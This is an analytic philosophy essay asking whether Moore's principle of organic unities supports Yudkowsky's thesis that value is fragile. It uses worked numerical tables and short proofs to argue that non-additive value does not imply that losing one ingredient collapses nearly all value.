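# Does value that is not additive collapse when one ingredient is lost?

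## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

The fragility of value is the thesis that the long-run future could contain nearly everything people care about, lack one thing, and be worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in a January 2009 blog essay, *Value is Fragile*, which the site Read the Sequences reprints. The thesis is much stronger than an older idea from ethics, which the British philosopher G. E. Moore called organic unity, that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Organic unity can seem to support Yudkowsky's thesis because both deny that value is additive, but someone can accept organic unity without accepting the fragility of value.

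### The thesis as Yudkowsky states it

In the essay's central sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their own morals.) He thinks a good future could look very different from the present, and pictures a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like humans, with pleasures he could not begin to empathise with. But he expects a future cut off from human values to be dull.

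The essay's title comes from a later passage, where he says that human value has more than one dimension whose loss, on its own, would make the future "null": "A single blow and all value shatters." He adds that not every single blow would do this, but more than one would. His three candidates are a future without variety, a future of pleasant feelings with nothing real behind them, and a future of real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

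The claim in the "single blow" passage is much bolder than the central sentence. The central sentence could be true simply because a future shaped by goals that owe nothing to human values might lack every ingredient of a good future at once. Yudkowsky's stock example is a universe full of paperclips, which would be worthless on any theory of how the ingredients combine, including plain addition. In the "single blow" passage, only one ingredient is missing. The fragility-of-value thesis proper is this bolder claim that there is more than one thing whose loss, by itself, would leave the future nearly worthless.

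The essay contains little argument for this claim. Yudkowsky says the defence rests on about three quarters of his posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he was then writing for. He adds that a summary would take him more than a day and that he will simply state the conclusion.

The analogy that people usually remember came later, in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a statement of the basic views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to the post, getting a goal system 90% right does not yield 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him.

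The phone number analogy is vivid, but it doesn't support the thesis. The strong claim holds for phone numbers because engineers designed the telephone network so that one wrong digit reaches a different person or nobody. Readers who already think that a good future depends on friendship as a phone number depends on each digit will find the analogy apt, but it gives no reason to agree to readers who think that losing friendship is more like losing one novel from a shelf of ten. The analogy does show that getting 90% of a description right doesn't always preserve 90% of the value, but whether that is true of the future is the question at issue. It is also stronger than Yudkowsky's claim, because all ten digits are indispensable and he claims only that more than one ingredient is.

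A numerical version has the same gap. In *Complexity of value*, a LessWrong wiki article he edited with others, Yudkowsky imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long. He writes that an AI working from only 950 of those bytes may create 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance because the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious. The figures are illustrative. A requirement's length in bytes has no particular connection with how much value depends on it, so the example comes out at zero only for a reader who already thinks that a life without a conscious subject is worth nothing.

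The older LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states the thesis less strongly, saying that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results that most people would now consider unacceptable. "Could" is weaker than "would", and "unacceptable" is much weaker than "almost worthless". People might reasonably refuse to accept a future that lost a third of the achievable value, even though it kept the other two thirds. MIRI makes the stronger claim that for some dimensions of value, more than one though not necessarily all, eliminating just that dimension would eliminate almost all value from the future.

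Fragility also differs from complexity, although the wiki articles treat them together. The complexity thesis is that no short rule generates everything people value. Both articles illustrate it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and good reputation. The list may well be irreducible, but it does not follow that a world without good reputation, or even without beauty, would be nearly worthless. Value could be complex and still quite robust if it is the sum of many separate items. It could also be simple but very fragile if it depends on just two things, each useless without the other.

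### The two claims in symbols

Suppose a whole W, which may be a life, a world or a future, consists of ingredients numbered 1 to n. V(W) is the value of the whole, v(i) is the value that ingredient i has separately, and V(W − i) is the value of the whole without ingredient i but with the rest kept.

The weak claim is that, for at least some wholes,

V(W) ≠ v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n).

In words: the value of the whole is not the sum of the values of its parts. Value of this kind is non-additive.

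The strong claim is that, for a good future W with V(W) greater than zero, there is an ingredient i such that

V(W − i) ≤ e × V(W),

where e is some small share, say 0.05. In words: take away that one ingredient, leave everything else in place, and at most 5% of the value remains. Call the fraction V(W − i) / V(W) the retained share, call a drop to e or below a near-total collapse, and call an ingredient that causes one by its absence a critical ingredient. The fragility-of-value thesis is then the strong claim made for at least two ingredients.

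The weak claim is only that the value of a future differs from the sum of the separate values of its ingredients, by any amount and in either direction. If the separate values add up to 1,000, the weak claim is true whether the whole is worth 1,001, 5,000 or 200. The strong claim is about how much value is lost when an ingredient is lost. Without that magnitude, it would be only the claim that losing some ingredient would make things worse, which almost everybody already believes.

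Yudkowsky's thesis implies the weak claim, provided that no ingredient has negative value. The thesis holds that more than one ingredient is critical. A single critical ingredient is compatible with addition. If consciousness were worth 96 and everything else together 4, losing consciousness would leave 4% of the value, with no interaction between the ingredients. But if value were additive, two critical ingredients would each have to supply at least 95% of the total, and together at least 190%, which is impossible unless other ingredients have negative value and bring the total back down. To derive the thesis from organic unity, a defender would need the converse, that the weak claim implies the thesis. The future worth 1,001 already suggests that much would be missing from that inference.

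Neither claim depends on what value ultimately is. A realist, who thinks that things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them, can read V as the true measure of goodness. A subjectivist, who thinks that goodness depends on what someone cares about, can read V as a measure of goodness based on what a person or species cares about.

### What "nearly all value" presupposes

A 95% loss of value is a ratio, and ratios make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. Similarly, we can't say what share of its value a future retains without defining zero value. We also need a unit, or at least some account of what makes one difference in value twice as large as another.

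Both claims come from Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which is about whether the future, if we avoid extinction, would by default come close to the best one achievable. To measure closeness, they give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They use gambles between these two outcomes to set the values in between. If a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is better than getting some other future for certain, then that other future has a value below 0.5, and a best feasible future is more than twice as good. If the gamble has to offer a 70% chance of a best feasible future to be exactly as good as the certain one, the certain one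 has a value of 0.7.

This rests on the standard theory of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral views that can rank any two prospects (futures or gambles over futures), rank them transitively, and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could balance them. Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse their order. A view that meets all the conditions is equivalent to assigning each future a number and ranking gambles by their average number. The theory does not fix the zero or the unit of these numbers, so somebody has to choose them.

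On the gamble scale, if a future that lacks one ingredient but keeps everything else is worth at most 5% of the full future, then a 6% chance of the full future, with a 94% chance of extinction, is better than having the incomplete future for certain. That is a lot for a believer in the strong claim to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill face a milder form of this difficulty. Their thesis implies that people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They say this is not intuitively obvious, though in the end they accept it. Their cut-offs are also much more lenient than Yudkowsky's. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best, so a future at 0.4 counts for them as having lost most of the achievable value, but not nearly all of it.

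Suppose the full future W has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. Let the incomplete future be the same as W but without friendship, so that people live long, healthy, interesting lives but nobody is close to anybody. If someone judges that getting this future for certain is exactly as good as a 40% chance of W and a 60% chance of extinction, its value is 0.40. Its retained share is also 0.40, so the loss is serious but nothing like a collapse.

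Moving the zero to z on the old scale changes the retained share to (0.40 − z) / (1 − z).

| Outcome placed at zero | Its value with extinction at 0 | Retained share without friendship |
|---|---|---|
| A future of widespread misery | −1 | 70% |
| Extinction | 0 | 40% |
| The present world, continued indefinitely | 0.38 | about 3% |

The person ranks every future and every gamble the same way in all three rows, yet friendship is a critical ingredient in the last row and far from critical in the first. Someone who says "without friendship we would have gained almost nothing" may be measuring from the present, while someone who replies that it would still be far better than no future at all is measuring from extinction, so both may be right.

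Yudkowsky does not say which outcome has zero value. But he says that a universe without consciousness "might as well not be", and he repeatedly contrasts the good future with a universe of paperclips with nobody in it. Both suggest a zero at or near the value of an empty universe, so it seems fair to treat extinction as the zero point. This is also the reading that makes the thesis interesting, because if zero were set high enough, almost any loss would count as a collapse.

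The weak claim, unlike the strong one, can be stated without deciding what counts as zero value. If additivity means that the value of the whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, it does depend on where zero is set, because adding 10 to every value raises the whole by 10 and the sum of n parts by 10 times n. But additivity can also mean that adding an ingredient always makes the same difference, whatever other ingredients are present. Changing the zero doesn't affect those differences, so denying additivity in this sense doesn't require a zero.

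Some moral views allow no scale of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention views on which certain pairs of prospects cannot be compared at all. People who hold such a view can still say that a future without friendship would be terribly worse, but they may be unable to say whether it keeps 3% of the value or 40%. For them, the strong claim has no definite meaning until someone rephrases it.

### Absent from the world, or absent from the goals

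An ingredient can be lost in two ways. It may be absent from the world, as when there is no friendship or nobody is conscious. Or it may be absent from the goals of whoever shapes the world, as when a ruler, a civilisation or a machine pursues aims that don't include friendship. The strong claim as stated above is about the first kind of loss, but nearly all of Yudkowsky's illustrations are about the second. In his essay he asks the reader to imagine a mind that contains almost the whole specification of human value but leaves out boredom, and MIRI's phone number is an analogy for a goal system that is 90% right.

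An ingredient can be lost from people's goals or from the world, and neither loss guarantees the other. People can want friendship and fail to get it. Something that is missing from everyone's ultimate goals can still be plentiful, because it is useful for something else or comes about as a side effect. Dropping one ingredient from the goals can also remove several from the world. The mind without boredom spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience, so its world lacks learning and lives that develop, as well as variety. That future may well be close to worthless, but this is weak evidence about how much value would be lost if only variety were missing.

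Yudkowsky tries to connect the two claims with the premise that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them takes action to create them. This premise is about how the world works, not about value, so people can dispute it on factual grounds.

A toy model from the forum post *On the fragility of values* illustrates the premise. In the model, U measures how good the world really is and equals the lowest of a hundred components, which include friendship, love and autonomy. A machine maximises a second measure, which is the same except that its designers forgot autonomy. The machine never raises autonomy above zero, so U is zero however high the other ninety-nine components are.

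Two assumptions produce that result. The first is that the value of the whole equals its lowest component. This builds in the strong claim from the start, and for all hundred ingredients, which is again more than Yudkowsky asserts. If U were the average of the components, a world with no autonomy and the other ninety-nine at their maximum would keep 99% of its value. The second assumption is that the machine produces only what it aims at. A commenter under the post objected that the modern world makes large amounts of carbon dioxide without anybody trying to maximise it. The reply was that most things nobody aims at do not turn up as by-products, and that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature. That seems right about molecules in general, but less clearly so about autonomy or knowledge, which are useful for many other ends. Another comment in the thread makes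 roughly this point about autonomy.

The post also shows that "90% right" means little until someone says what the percentage measures. Suppose the machine's goal contains all of U, correctly weighted, plus an irrelevant extra term that always lies between 0 and 1. The machine can gain at most one unit from the extra term, so it will never give up more than one unit of U for it. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the world it makes is nearly as good as the best available. Forgetting one item of a hundred also looks like a slight error, but in this model it loses all the value.

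## What do philosophers mean when they say a whole is not the sum of its parts?

The weak claim, that value is non-additive, owes its standard form to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore introduces it in the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, and applies it in the last, *The Ideal*, where he asks which things are good in themselves and how good they are. Both chapters are about intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the value that something has "for its own sake". Money lacks intrinsic value because it is worth having for what it buys. Pleasure is the usual candidate for something that has intrinsic value.

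### The principle of organic unities

In the opening chapter, Moore warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A single exception would justify that warning. In the closing chapter, he writes that the value of a whole is "neither identical with nor proportional to" the sum, which reads like a claim about every whole. His examples support only the cautious version, which is the one that matches the weak claim.

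From the start, he allows that a whole can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. He thinks it certain that two good things, or a good thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole worth immensely more than their sum. He is just as certain that two bad things, or a bad thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole much worse than their sum. It seems to him that indifferent things alone can form a whole of great value, good or bad. He is least sure whether adding something bad can improve a good whole, and whether two bad things can make a good one, but he counts both as possible.

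Moore took the word "organic" from philosophers influenced by Hegel, but he used it to mean only that the value of a whole differs in amount from the sum of the values of its parts. In a living body, some organs keep each other going, so that if one fails the others die. Moore says explicitly that his term implies no causal relation between the parts, though the comparison with a body is tempting to anyone who thinks that value is fragile. His example is a painting, whose parts do not keep one another in existence, although some of them may be essential to its value. He also rejects the Hegelian idea that a part has no meaning apart from its whole.

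### Testing the parts in isolation

To compare a whole with its parts, we need to know what the parts are worth. Moore asks whether a thing would be good if it existed by itself, "in absolute isolation", and compares things by what each would be worth on its own. One purpose of the test is to exclude things that are useful but not good in themselves. Moore says that perhaps nothing very good could exist in this world without freedom, but that freedom has no value in itself. Something can therefore be indispensable in practice without being part of what makes a world good.

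The test also guards against the subtler mistake of inferring that if one part of a valuable whole is worthless alone, all the value must lie in the other parts. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a world without consciousness, and in particular without pleasure, would have no value, and concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Love or the awareness of beauty may add a great deal of value when pleasure is present, even if nothing is good without pleasure.

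The premise that Moore grants here for the sake of argument would make pleasure a critical ingredient. He comes close to endorsing something like it in *The Ideal*, where he says "it might even be maintained" that only wholes with some pleasure in them have any great value. But he doesn't argue for it, and it doesn't follow from the principle of organic unities. It is the kind of claim philosophers make when they call something a conditional good.

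The isolation test cannot be carried out literally. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) agrees with Noah Lemos that nothing can exist entirely by itself. John's being pleased, for example, requires at least John and a time at which he is pleased. Zimmerman and Lemos recommend considering only the state itself and ignoring everything around it, which Zimmerman thinks is what Moore intended.

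Moore insists that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. If a worthless thing belongs to a very valuable whole, inferring that the thing must have become valuable would be like inferring that each of two stones is two. A part is also more than a means to the whole. If the laws of nature were different, we might get the same good without the means we now need, but we could never get it without one of its parts.

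If the parts keep their values, any difference must belong to the whole. Moore distinguishes the value that a whole has "as a whole", which comes solely from the combination, from the value it has "on the whole", which is the total. With two parts, the relation is

V(W) = v(1) + v(2) + c,

where v(1) and v(2) are the values the parts have separately and c is the value of the combination as such. In words: the total is the value of each part plus an extra amount, which may be negative, for their being together. The weak claim is that c is not always zero.

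### Which way the examples point

Moore's first example is being conscious of a beautiful object. He thinks that a beautiful object has comparatively little value if nobody is aware of it. Mere consciousness can't be worth much either, because being conscious of a neutral object, such as a blank wall, may have next to no value. Yet he judges that being conscious of something beautiful has great value. So the value of the whole far exceeds the sum of the values of its parts, and c is large and positive.

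In *The Ideal*, Moore divides the experience further. Somebody might hear all the notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and even feel the right emotion, without being aware of any melodic or harmonic relations between the notes. Or they might feel the emotion without being conscious of the music at all. Moore expects readers to agree that neither experience has anything like the value of appreciating the symphony. The emotion may have little or no value by itself, and when somebody feels it towards something ugly, the resulting state of mind is often very bad.

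These cases are the closest Moore comes to Yudkowsky's thesis. If we remove the awareness from someone's appreciation of a symphony, very little of value is left. But the loss is confined to one experience, and we conclude that little is left by judging the remaining parts one at a time. That conclusion doesn't follow from the principle that a whole's value can differ from the sum of its parts' values.

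Moore treats deserved punishment as a combination of two evils, wickedness and pain. He thinks that when a wicked person suffers for their wickedness, the two together may be less bad than either alone, provided the pain is not too intense. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain −6, for a sum of −16. For the whole to be worth −5, the extra value c has to be +11. As with beauty, c is positive, but the total is still negative, and Moore sees no reason to think that such a whole is ever good overall. With these numbers, punishment is better than leaving the wickedness unpunished only if c is more than 6. If c were 3, value would still be non-additive, but punishing the offender would make things worse.

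Courage and compassion also involve something bad, since nobody can feel compassion without the idea of someone's suffering. Moore concludes that the best possible world would include awareness of evils, but these need only be imaginary, like the sufferings of King Lear. He grants that organic unities could in principle make real suffering necessary to a perfect world, but he thinks real evils always outweigh the good of responding to them well.

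In the case of Schadenfreude, or malicious pleasure, the extra value is negative. If pleasure is good, then enjoying another person's pain would seem to make things better. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, points out that an additive view seems committed to saying so. Moore thinks instead that, for a given amount of pain, the more someone enjoys it, the worse things are.

Zimmerman supplies some numbers, which he admits are made up. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10 and his being pleased, by itself, is worth +5, so c, the difference between the two, is −15. The badness of Mary's pain can't account for this difference, because John's gloating would be bad even if he were wrong in thinking that she is in pain.

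### Do the parts change their value?

Moore located the difference in the whole because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of its surroundings. John's feeling could be exactly the same whether he is enjoying Mary's pain or her happiness. Moore therefore has to say that the feeling is equally good in both cases, and that the badness of Schadenfreude comes from the whole.

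Other philosophers reject this restriction. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) discusses a distinction between intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, and final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. If the two can differ, something may be good for its own sake partly because of how it is related to other things. Kant's view of happiness has this form. As Heathwood summarises it, happiness is good only when a person with a good will has it. Somebody who thinks this way can say that, given what John takes pleasure in, his pleasure isn't good.

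Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, calls Moore's view the holistic interpretation and the rival view, which he attributes to Christine Korsgaard, the conditionality interpretation. Jonathan Dancy also holds that parts change their value with context. (The terminology is a trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* uses "holism" for Dancy's view and "atomism" for Moore's.)

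Hurka argues that the two readings can always agree about overall value. Whatever extra value a holist finds in the combination, a conditionalist can add to one of the parts. The punishment case shows how:

| | Holistic reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wickedness | −10 | −10 |
| Pain, when deserved | −6 | +5 |
| Extra value of the combination | +11 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The two readings also give the same value for what is left when a part is lost. Without the pain, for example, only unpunished wickedness remains, worth −10 on both. Since the retained share depends only on the totals before and after a loss, we can assess fragility without choosing between the readings. Value is also non-additive on both, because additivity concerns what the parts are worth separately. The figures in the conditional column add up, but they count the pain at +5, which is its value inside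 the whole.

The two readings still differ in how well they fit particular cases. On the conditional reading, deserved pain switches from being bad to being good, so plain joy would seem to be the right response. *Moore's Moral Philosophy* questions this, and suggests that a decent person would feel both satisfaction that justice is being done and sorrow at the suffering. On Moore's reading the pain is still bad, which explains that mixture. Schadenfreude seems to favour the conditional reading, since it is odd to look for something to be glad about in John's gloating.

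Philosophers have also looked for a general reason to prefer one reading. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argues for his view from what he takes to be an essential link between values and reasons. In *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), Campbell Brown accepts the link but thinks it supports Moore. Brown argues that an absurd atomism follows if wholes are always worth the sum of their parts (additivism) and parts never change their value (invariabilism), so one of these claims must be false. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Brown sides with Moore, partly because letting the values of parts vary creates many more values than anyone needs.

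Brown also challenges Dancy, as *Atomism/Holism about Value* recounts. If John enjoys Mary's pain, why say that his pleasure becomes bad because of its object, rather than that her pain becomes worse because he enjoys it? Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the badness to the combination. The conditional reading also makes the isolation test unreliable, since a thing that is good on its own may not be good when combined with other things.

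### Can addition be saved?

Zimmerman agrees that Schadenfreude is bad, but he doubts that it is an organic unity, because he denies that it contains anything good. He reasons that if something is good, it is fitting for anyone who contemplates it to favour it for its own sake, and he finds nothing to favour in this way when Schadenfreude occurs. He calls the bare state of John's being pleased, without reference to what pleases him, "evaluatively inadequate", meaning that it is too incomplete to be good, bad or even neutral. In his view, only the fuller state of John's being pleased at Mary's pain has a value, which is −10, so there is no separate +5 for the pleasure.

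Zimmerman shows that even a very simple hedonist has a use for this idea, though it may sound like a device invented to get rid of one example. Suppose that the value of a pleasure is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50. The bare fact that John is pleased, with no duration or intensity given, has no such value. Lemos objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being pained, which is puzzling if neither has any value. Zimmerman replies that we prefer it because of the more specific pleasure and pain that must underlie the two descriptions.

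Zimmerman says he finds it odd that parts should keep the same values inside a whole that they would have outside it, as Moore thinks, but he does not find it odd that they would have those values outside it. The weak claim is only about the values that ingredients have separately, so it can survive even if he is right about Schadenfreude, at least if the pleasure that John might have had on its own counts as the same ingredient.

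The argument also doesn't apply to every case. In compassion, which Zimmerman calls *Mitleid*, Jane is pained at Mary's pain. Many philosophers think her compassion is good, and Zimmerman accepts this for the sake of argument. But it also seems fitting to regret that Jane is in pain, so here, unlike in Schadenfreude, a part seems to have its own value, sharply different from that of the whole. He thinks deserved punishment raises the same problem. In an earlier book he treated compassion the same way as Schadenfreude, which he now regards as a mistake.

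Zimmerman falls back on the suggestion that compassion has another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, which might be good enough to balance the badness of her pain. He concedes that he has no argument for this and only knows of no good reason to deny it. The suggestion is unsatisfying because the appropriateness of Jane's pain seems to lie in its relation to Mary's. W. D. Ross, whom Zimmerman quotes, had already protested that the presence of several elements together "cannot fairly be called another element". Zimmerman thinks this is less obvious for states than for objects. Even so, counting the appropriateness as a part looks a lot like renaming Moore's extra value.

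Heathwood's survey also covers examples about whole lives. Some philosophers hold that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, even if the values of the days have the same sum. Others hold that a life of varied days is better than one spent doing exactly the same thing every day, even if the individual days are equally good. Critics reply that progress and variety are very useful. Monotony causes boredom, for instance, and people may be unable to ignore this when they compare the two lives.

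The example of the varied life matters for Yudkowsky because a future without variety is one of his three candidates for a future that has lost everything. The critics' reply doesn't apply directly to his imagined mind that cannot get bored, though it may help explain why readers, who can get bored, recoil from that mind's future. But the philosophers who accept the example say only that the varied life is better, not that the repetitive one is worth almost nothing.

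For malicious pleasure, Heathwood mentions the Kantian reply that the pleasure isn't good in the first place, and Zimmerman's reply that the bare pleasure has no value. He thinks a strategy like Zimmerman's might save the simple additive view if it worked for every example that still needs explaining on reflection, but he does not claim that it does. Zimmerman himself leaves open whether there are any organic unities, and maintains only that Moore was not entitled to call their existence certain.

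### What the principle leaves open

Zimmerman isn't sure that much depends on whether Moore's principle is true, because its supporters and opponents usually agree about how good the wholes are. They disagree about how to divide that value among the parts. Two people could therefore agree about what share of its value each whole keeps when it loses an ingredient, and still disagree about the principle.

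Even if the principle is true, we also can't infer from it whether c is positive or negative. Moore concludes that a whole containing every good thing might be less valuable than one missing some of them, which should give pause to anyone who wants to use the principle to defend fragility. He even allows that the best possible whole might contain none of the goods we know. He thinks we could never be entitled to assert this, and he would include any good whose absence brings no visible benefit, but he needs separate judgements about particular goods to reach these conclusions.

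The size of the difference is also open, as it is in the weak claim. When Moore writes that a whole can be "immensely greater" in value than the sum of its parts, he is giving his opinion of certain combinations.

Moore writes that if we suppose a part removed, what remains is not the thing that we said had intrinsic value. He means that what remains is a different thing, whose value we have to judge afresh. The passage could easily be mistaken for a statement of fragility, but in *The Ideal* he adds that "the changed thing may have more value than, or as much value as" the original.

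If a whole has only two parts, c does determine how much value is lost when one part is lost. Suppose that contemplating beauty is worth 10 by itself, the beautiful object 1, and their combination an extra 60, for a total of 71. If nobody contemplates the object, only 1 is left, about 1% of the value. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, discusses theories with a similar two-part form, on which a person's good is a whole that combines a subjective state, such as pleasure, with an objective one, such as knowledge. If each is worth very little without the other, losing either would destroy nearly all the value.

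If a whole has three or more parts, removing one leaves a combination of the others, which may have extra value of its own. A future without friendship could still contain people who enjoy music and understand the world, and Moore's principle does not specify how much those things are worth together.

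## Does non-additive value imply that one loss destroys nearly everything?

Value can be non-additive without one loss destroying nearly everything, as an example with three ingredients shows. Suppose a world contains friendship, music and knowledge, each worth 10 by itself, and that extinction is worth 0. These numbers are made up, and neither Moore nor Yudkowsky gives the calculations that follow. If the values add, the three together are worth 30, and losing one leaves 20, or two thirds. The table compares this world with three others in which value is non-additive.

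| How the ingredients combine | One alone | Any two | All three | Retained share after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values add | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Each pair adds a bonus of 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| A bonus of 30 needs all three | 10 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Substitutes | 10 | 14 | 15 | 93% |

In the world with pair bonuses, any two ingredients enrich each other. For example, people enjoy music more with friends or when they know some history. Losing friendship removes its own 10 and two of the three bonuses, which leaves 30. Where the bonus needs all three ingredients, losing friendship removes the entire bonus and leaves 20. Substitutes are like three pastimes that would fill the same free evenings, where the first adds 10, the second 4 and the third 1.

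The last three worlds all satisfy the weak claim by a wide margin, since the whole is worth either twice the sum of the separate values or half of it. But the worst loss in the table still leaves a third of the value, whereas a near-total collapse would leave at most a twentieth. With substitutes, a loss destroys even less than it does in the additive world. So if all we know is that value is non-additive, we can't tell whether a loss will be larger or smaller than it would be if value were additive.

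In real examples of organic unities, too, losing one part can lower the value only slightly. Heathwood points out that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Painting over the patch would presumably make the picture only slightly less beautiful.

In both of the worlds worth 60, each ingredient alone is worth 10, yet losing one ingredient leaves half the value in one world and a third in the other. The figures 10 and 60 don't determine what the remaining pair is worth. The world would keep 95% of its value if any two ingredients were worth 57 together, but only 5% if any two were worth 3 because they interfered with each other.

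### How large the whole would have to be

Ingredients like these could produce a collapse, but only if the whole were worth far more than 60. Suppose that the ingredients that remain after a loss do not spoil one another, meaning that together they are worth at least the sum of their separate values. If the world loses ingredient i, then

V(W − i) ≥ the sum of v(j) over every ingredient j except i.

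A collapse requires V(W − i) ≤ e × V(W). Combining the two gives

V(W) ≥ (1/e) × the sum of v(j) over every ingredient j except i.

If one loss leaves at most a share e of the value, the whole must be worth at least 1/e times the sum of the remaining ingredients' separate values. For a 5% share, that is 20 times. Music and knowledge are worth 10 each, so losing friendship could cause such a collapse only if the whole were worth at least 400, more than thirteen times the sum of all three separate values. With ten such ingredients, the nine left after a loss would have separate values totaling 90, so the whole would have to be worth at least 1,800, or 18 times the sum of all ten.

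A world worth 400 might still keep a substantial share of its value after losing friendship. If the extra 370 depends on having all three ingredients, only the separate value of music and knowledge remains, which is 20, or exactly 5% of the original. But if the extra value comes equally from the three pairs, music and knowledge still contribute about 123 as a pair, and the world keeps 36% of its value.

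Substitutes spoil one another in this sense, since two of them are worth 14 together rather than 20. For them we can assume only that adding an ingredient never makes a world worse. Music and knowledge together are then worth at least 10, the value of music alone, so a collapse requires the whole to be worth at least 200, whereas the substitutes in the table are worth 15 in total.

A defender of fragility might reply that music and knowledge are worth nothing without friendship. Twenty times zero is zero, so the size condition would then rule nothing out. This reply is coherent, but it is a judgement about particular goods and doesn't follow from any principle about wholes and parts. The defender would also have to say that music and knowledge are worthless together without friendship, since two things that are worthless alone can be valuable as a pair.

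### Does a collapse imply that value is non-additive?

The reverse inference is much stronger. One critical ingredient is compatible with additive value, but Yudkowsky says that more than one loss would be fatal. If values add and no ingredient has negative value, at most one ingredient can carry more than half the total. The proof takes two lines:

Suppose v(1) and v(2) are each more than half of V(W). Then v(1) + v(2) > V(W).

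But V(W) is v(1) + v(2) plus other values, none of them negative, so v(1) + v(2) ≤ V(W), which is a contradiction.

If value is additive, losing an ingredient removes exactly what that ingredient is worth separately, so at most one loss can destroy more than half the value. The 5% cut-off therefore makes little difference. Additivity rules out even a mild version of the fragility thesis, on which either of two losses would destroy 60% of the value.

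A definition from auction theory helps show that the same limit holds for substitutes. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) studies auctions in which buyers can bid on bundles of goods. It measures a buyer's contribution by how much the total gains from the auction would fall if that buyer were absent. It defines buyers as substitutes if removing any group of them reduces the gains by at least the sum of the losses from removing each member alone. For example, two rival buyers may each be easy to replace while the other is there, but losing both may greatly reduce the gains.

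Maniyar writes about how to divide money fairly, but we can replace the buyers with ingredients. Removing all the ingredients destroys the entire value of the world, V(W), if an empty world is worth zero. So for substitutes, the losses from removing each ingredient alone cannot add up to more than V(W). In the table, each of those losses is 1, so they add up to 3, out of a total value of 15. Two losses of 95% would add up to 190% of V(W), so substitutes can't include two critical ingredients.

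Maniyar adds that diminishing contributions are sufficient for his condition but not necessary. Building the world one ingredient at a time shows why they are sufficient. The amounts that the ingredients add as they arrive sum to V(W). If contributions diminish, each ingredient adds at least as much as it would have added if it came last, which equals the value that would be lost by removing it.

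However, if we know only that the whole is worth no more than the sum of its parts, the losses from removing each ingredient separately can add up to more than the whole. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* distinguishes diminishing contributions from the looser condition that a combination of bundles is never worth more than the bundles separately. Three ingredients would meet the looser condition if any one is worth 4, any two are worth 6 and all three are worth 10. Removing any one of the three then lowers the value by 4, so the three losses add up to 12.

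Even under the looser condition, two ingredients can't both be critical if adding an ingredient never makes a world worse. Suppose friendship and variety are both critical in a future worth 100. Without friendship, everything else together is worth at most 5. Without variety, what remains is also worth at most 5, and since that includes friendship, friendship by itself is worth at most 5. The separate values of friendship and everything else therefore add up to at most 10, so at least 90 of the 100 has to come from combining them.

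In symbols, the combination has to supply at least (1 − 2e) × V(W). The fragility thesis therefore implies that some ingredients are complements and that they account for most of the value of the future. The weak claim that value is non-additive does not imply this, because it also holds when ingredients are substitutes.

The two claims therefore differ in what would refute them. The fragility thesis would be false if the value of a good future were just the sum of what its ingredients are worth separately, with none of them negative. But the thesis could still be true or false if Moore was right about organic unities.

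### When the remainder turns bad

The size condition assumes that the remaining ingredients don't make one another worse. If they do, value can collapse even when the whole isn't worth far more than the sum of its parts. Suppose intelligence, courage and kindness are worth 10 each alone and 60 together, but intelligence and courage without kindness produce clever, fearless cruelty worth −30. Losing kindness then takes the total from 60 to −30, which destroys more than all of the value, although the whole was worth only twice the sum of its parts.

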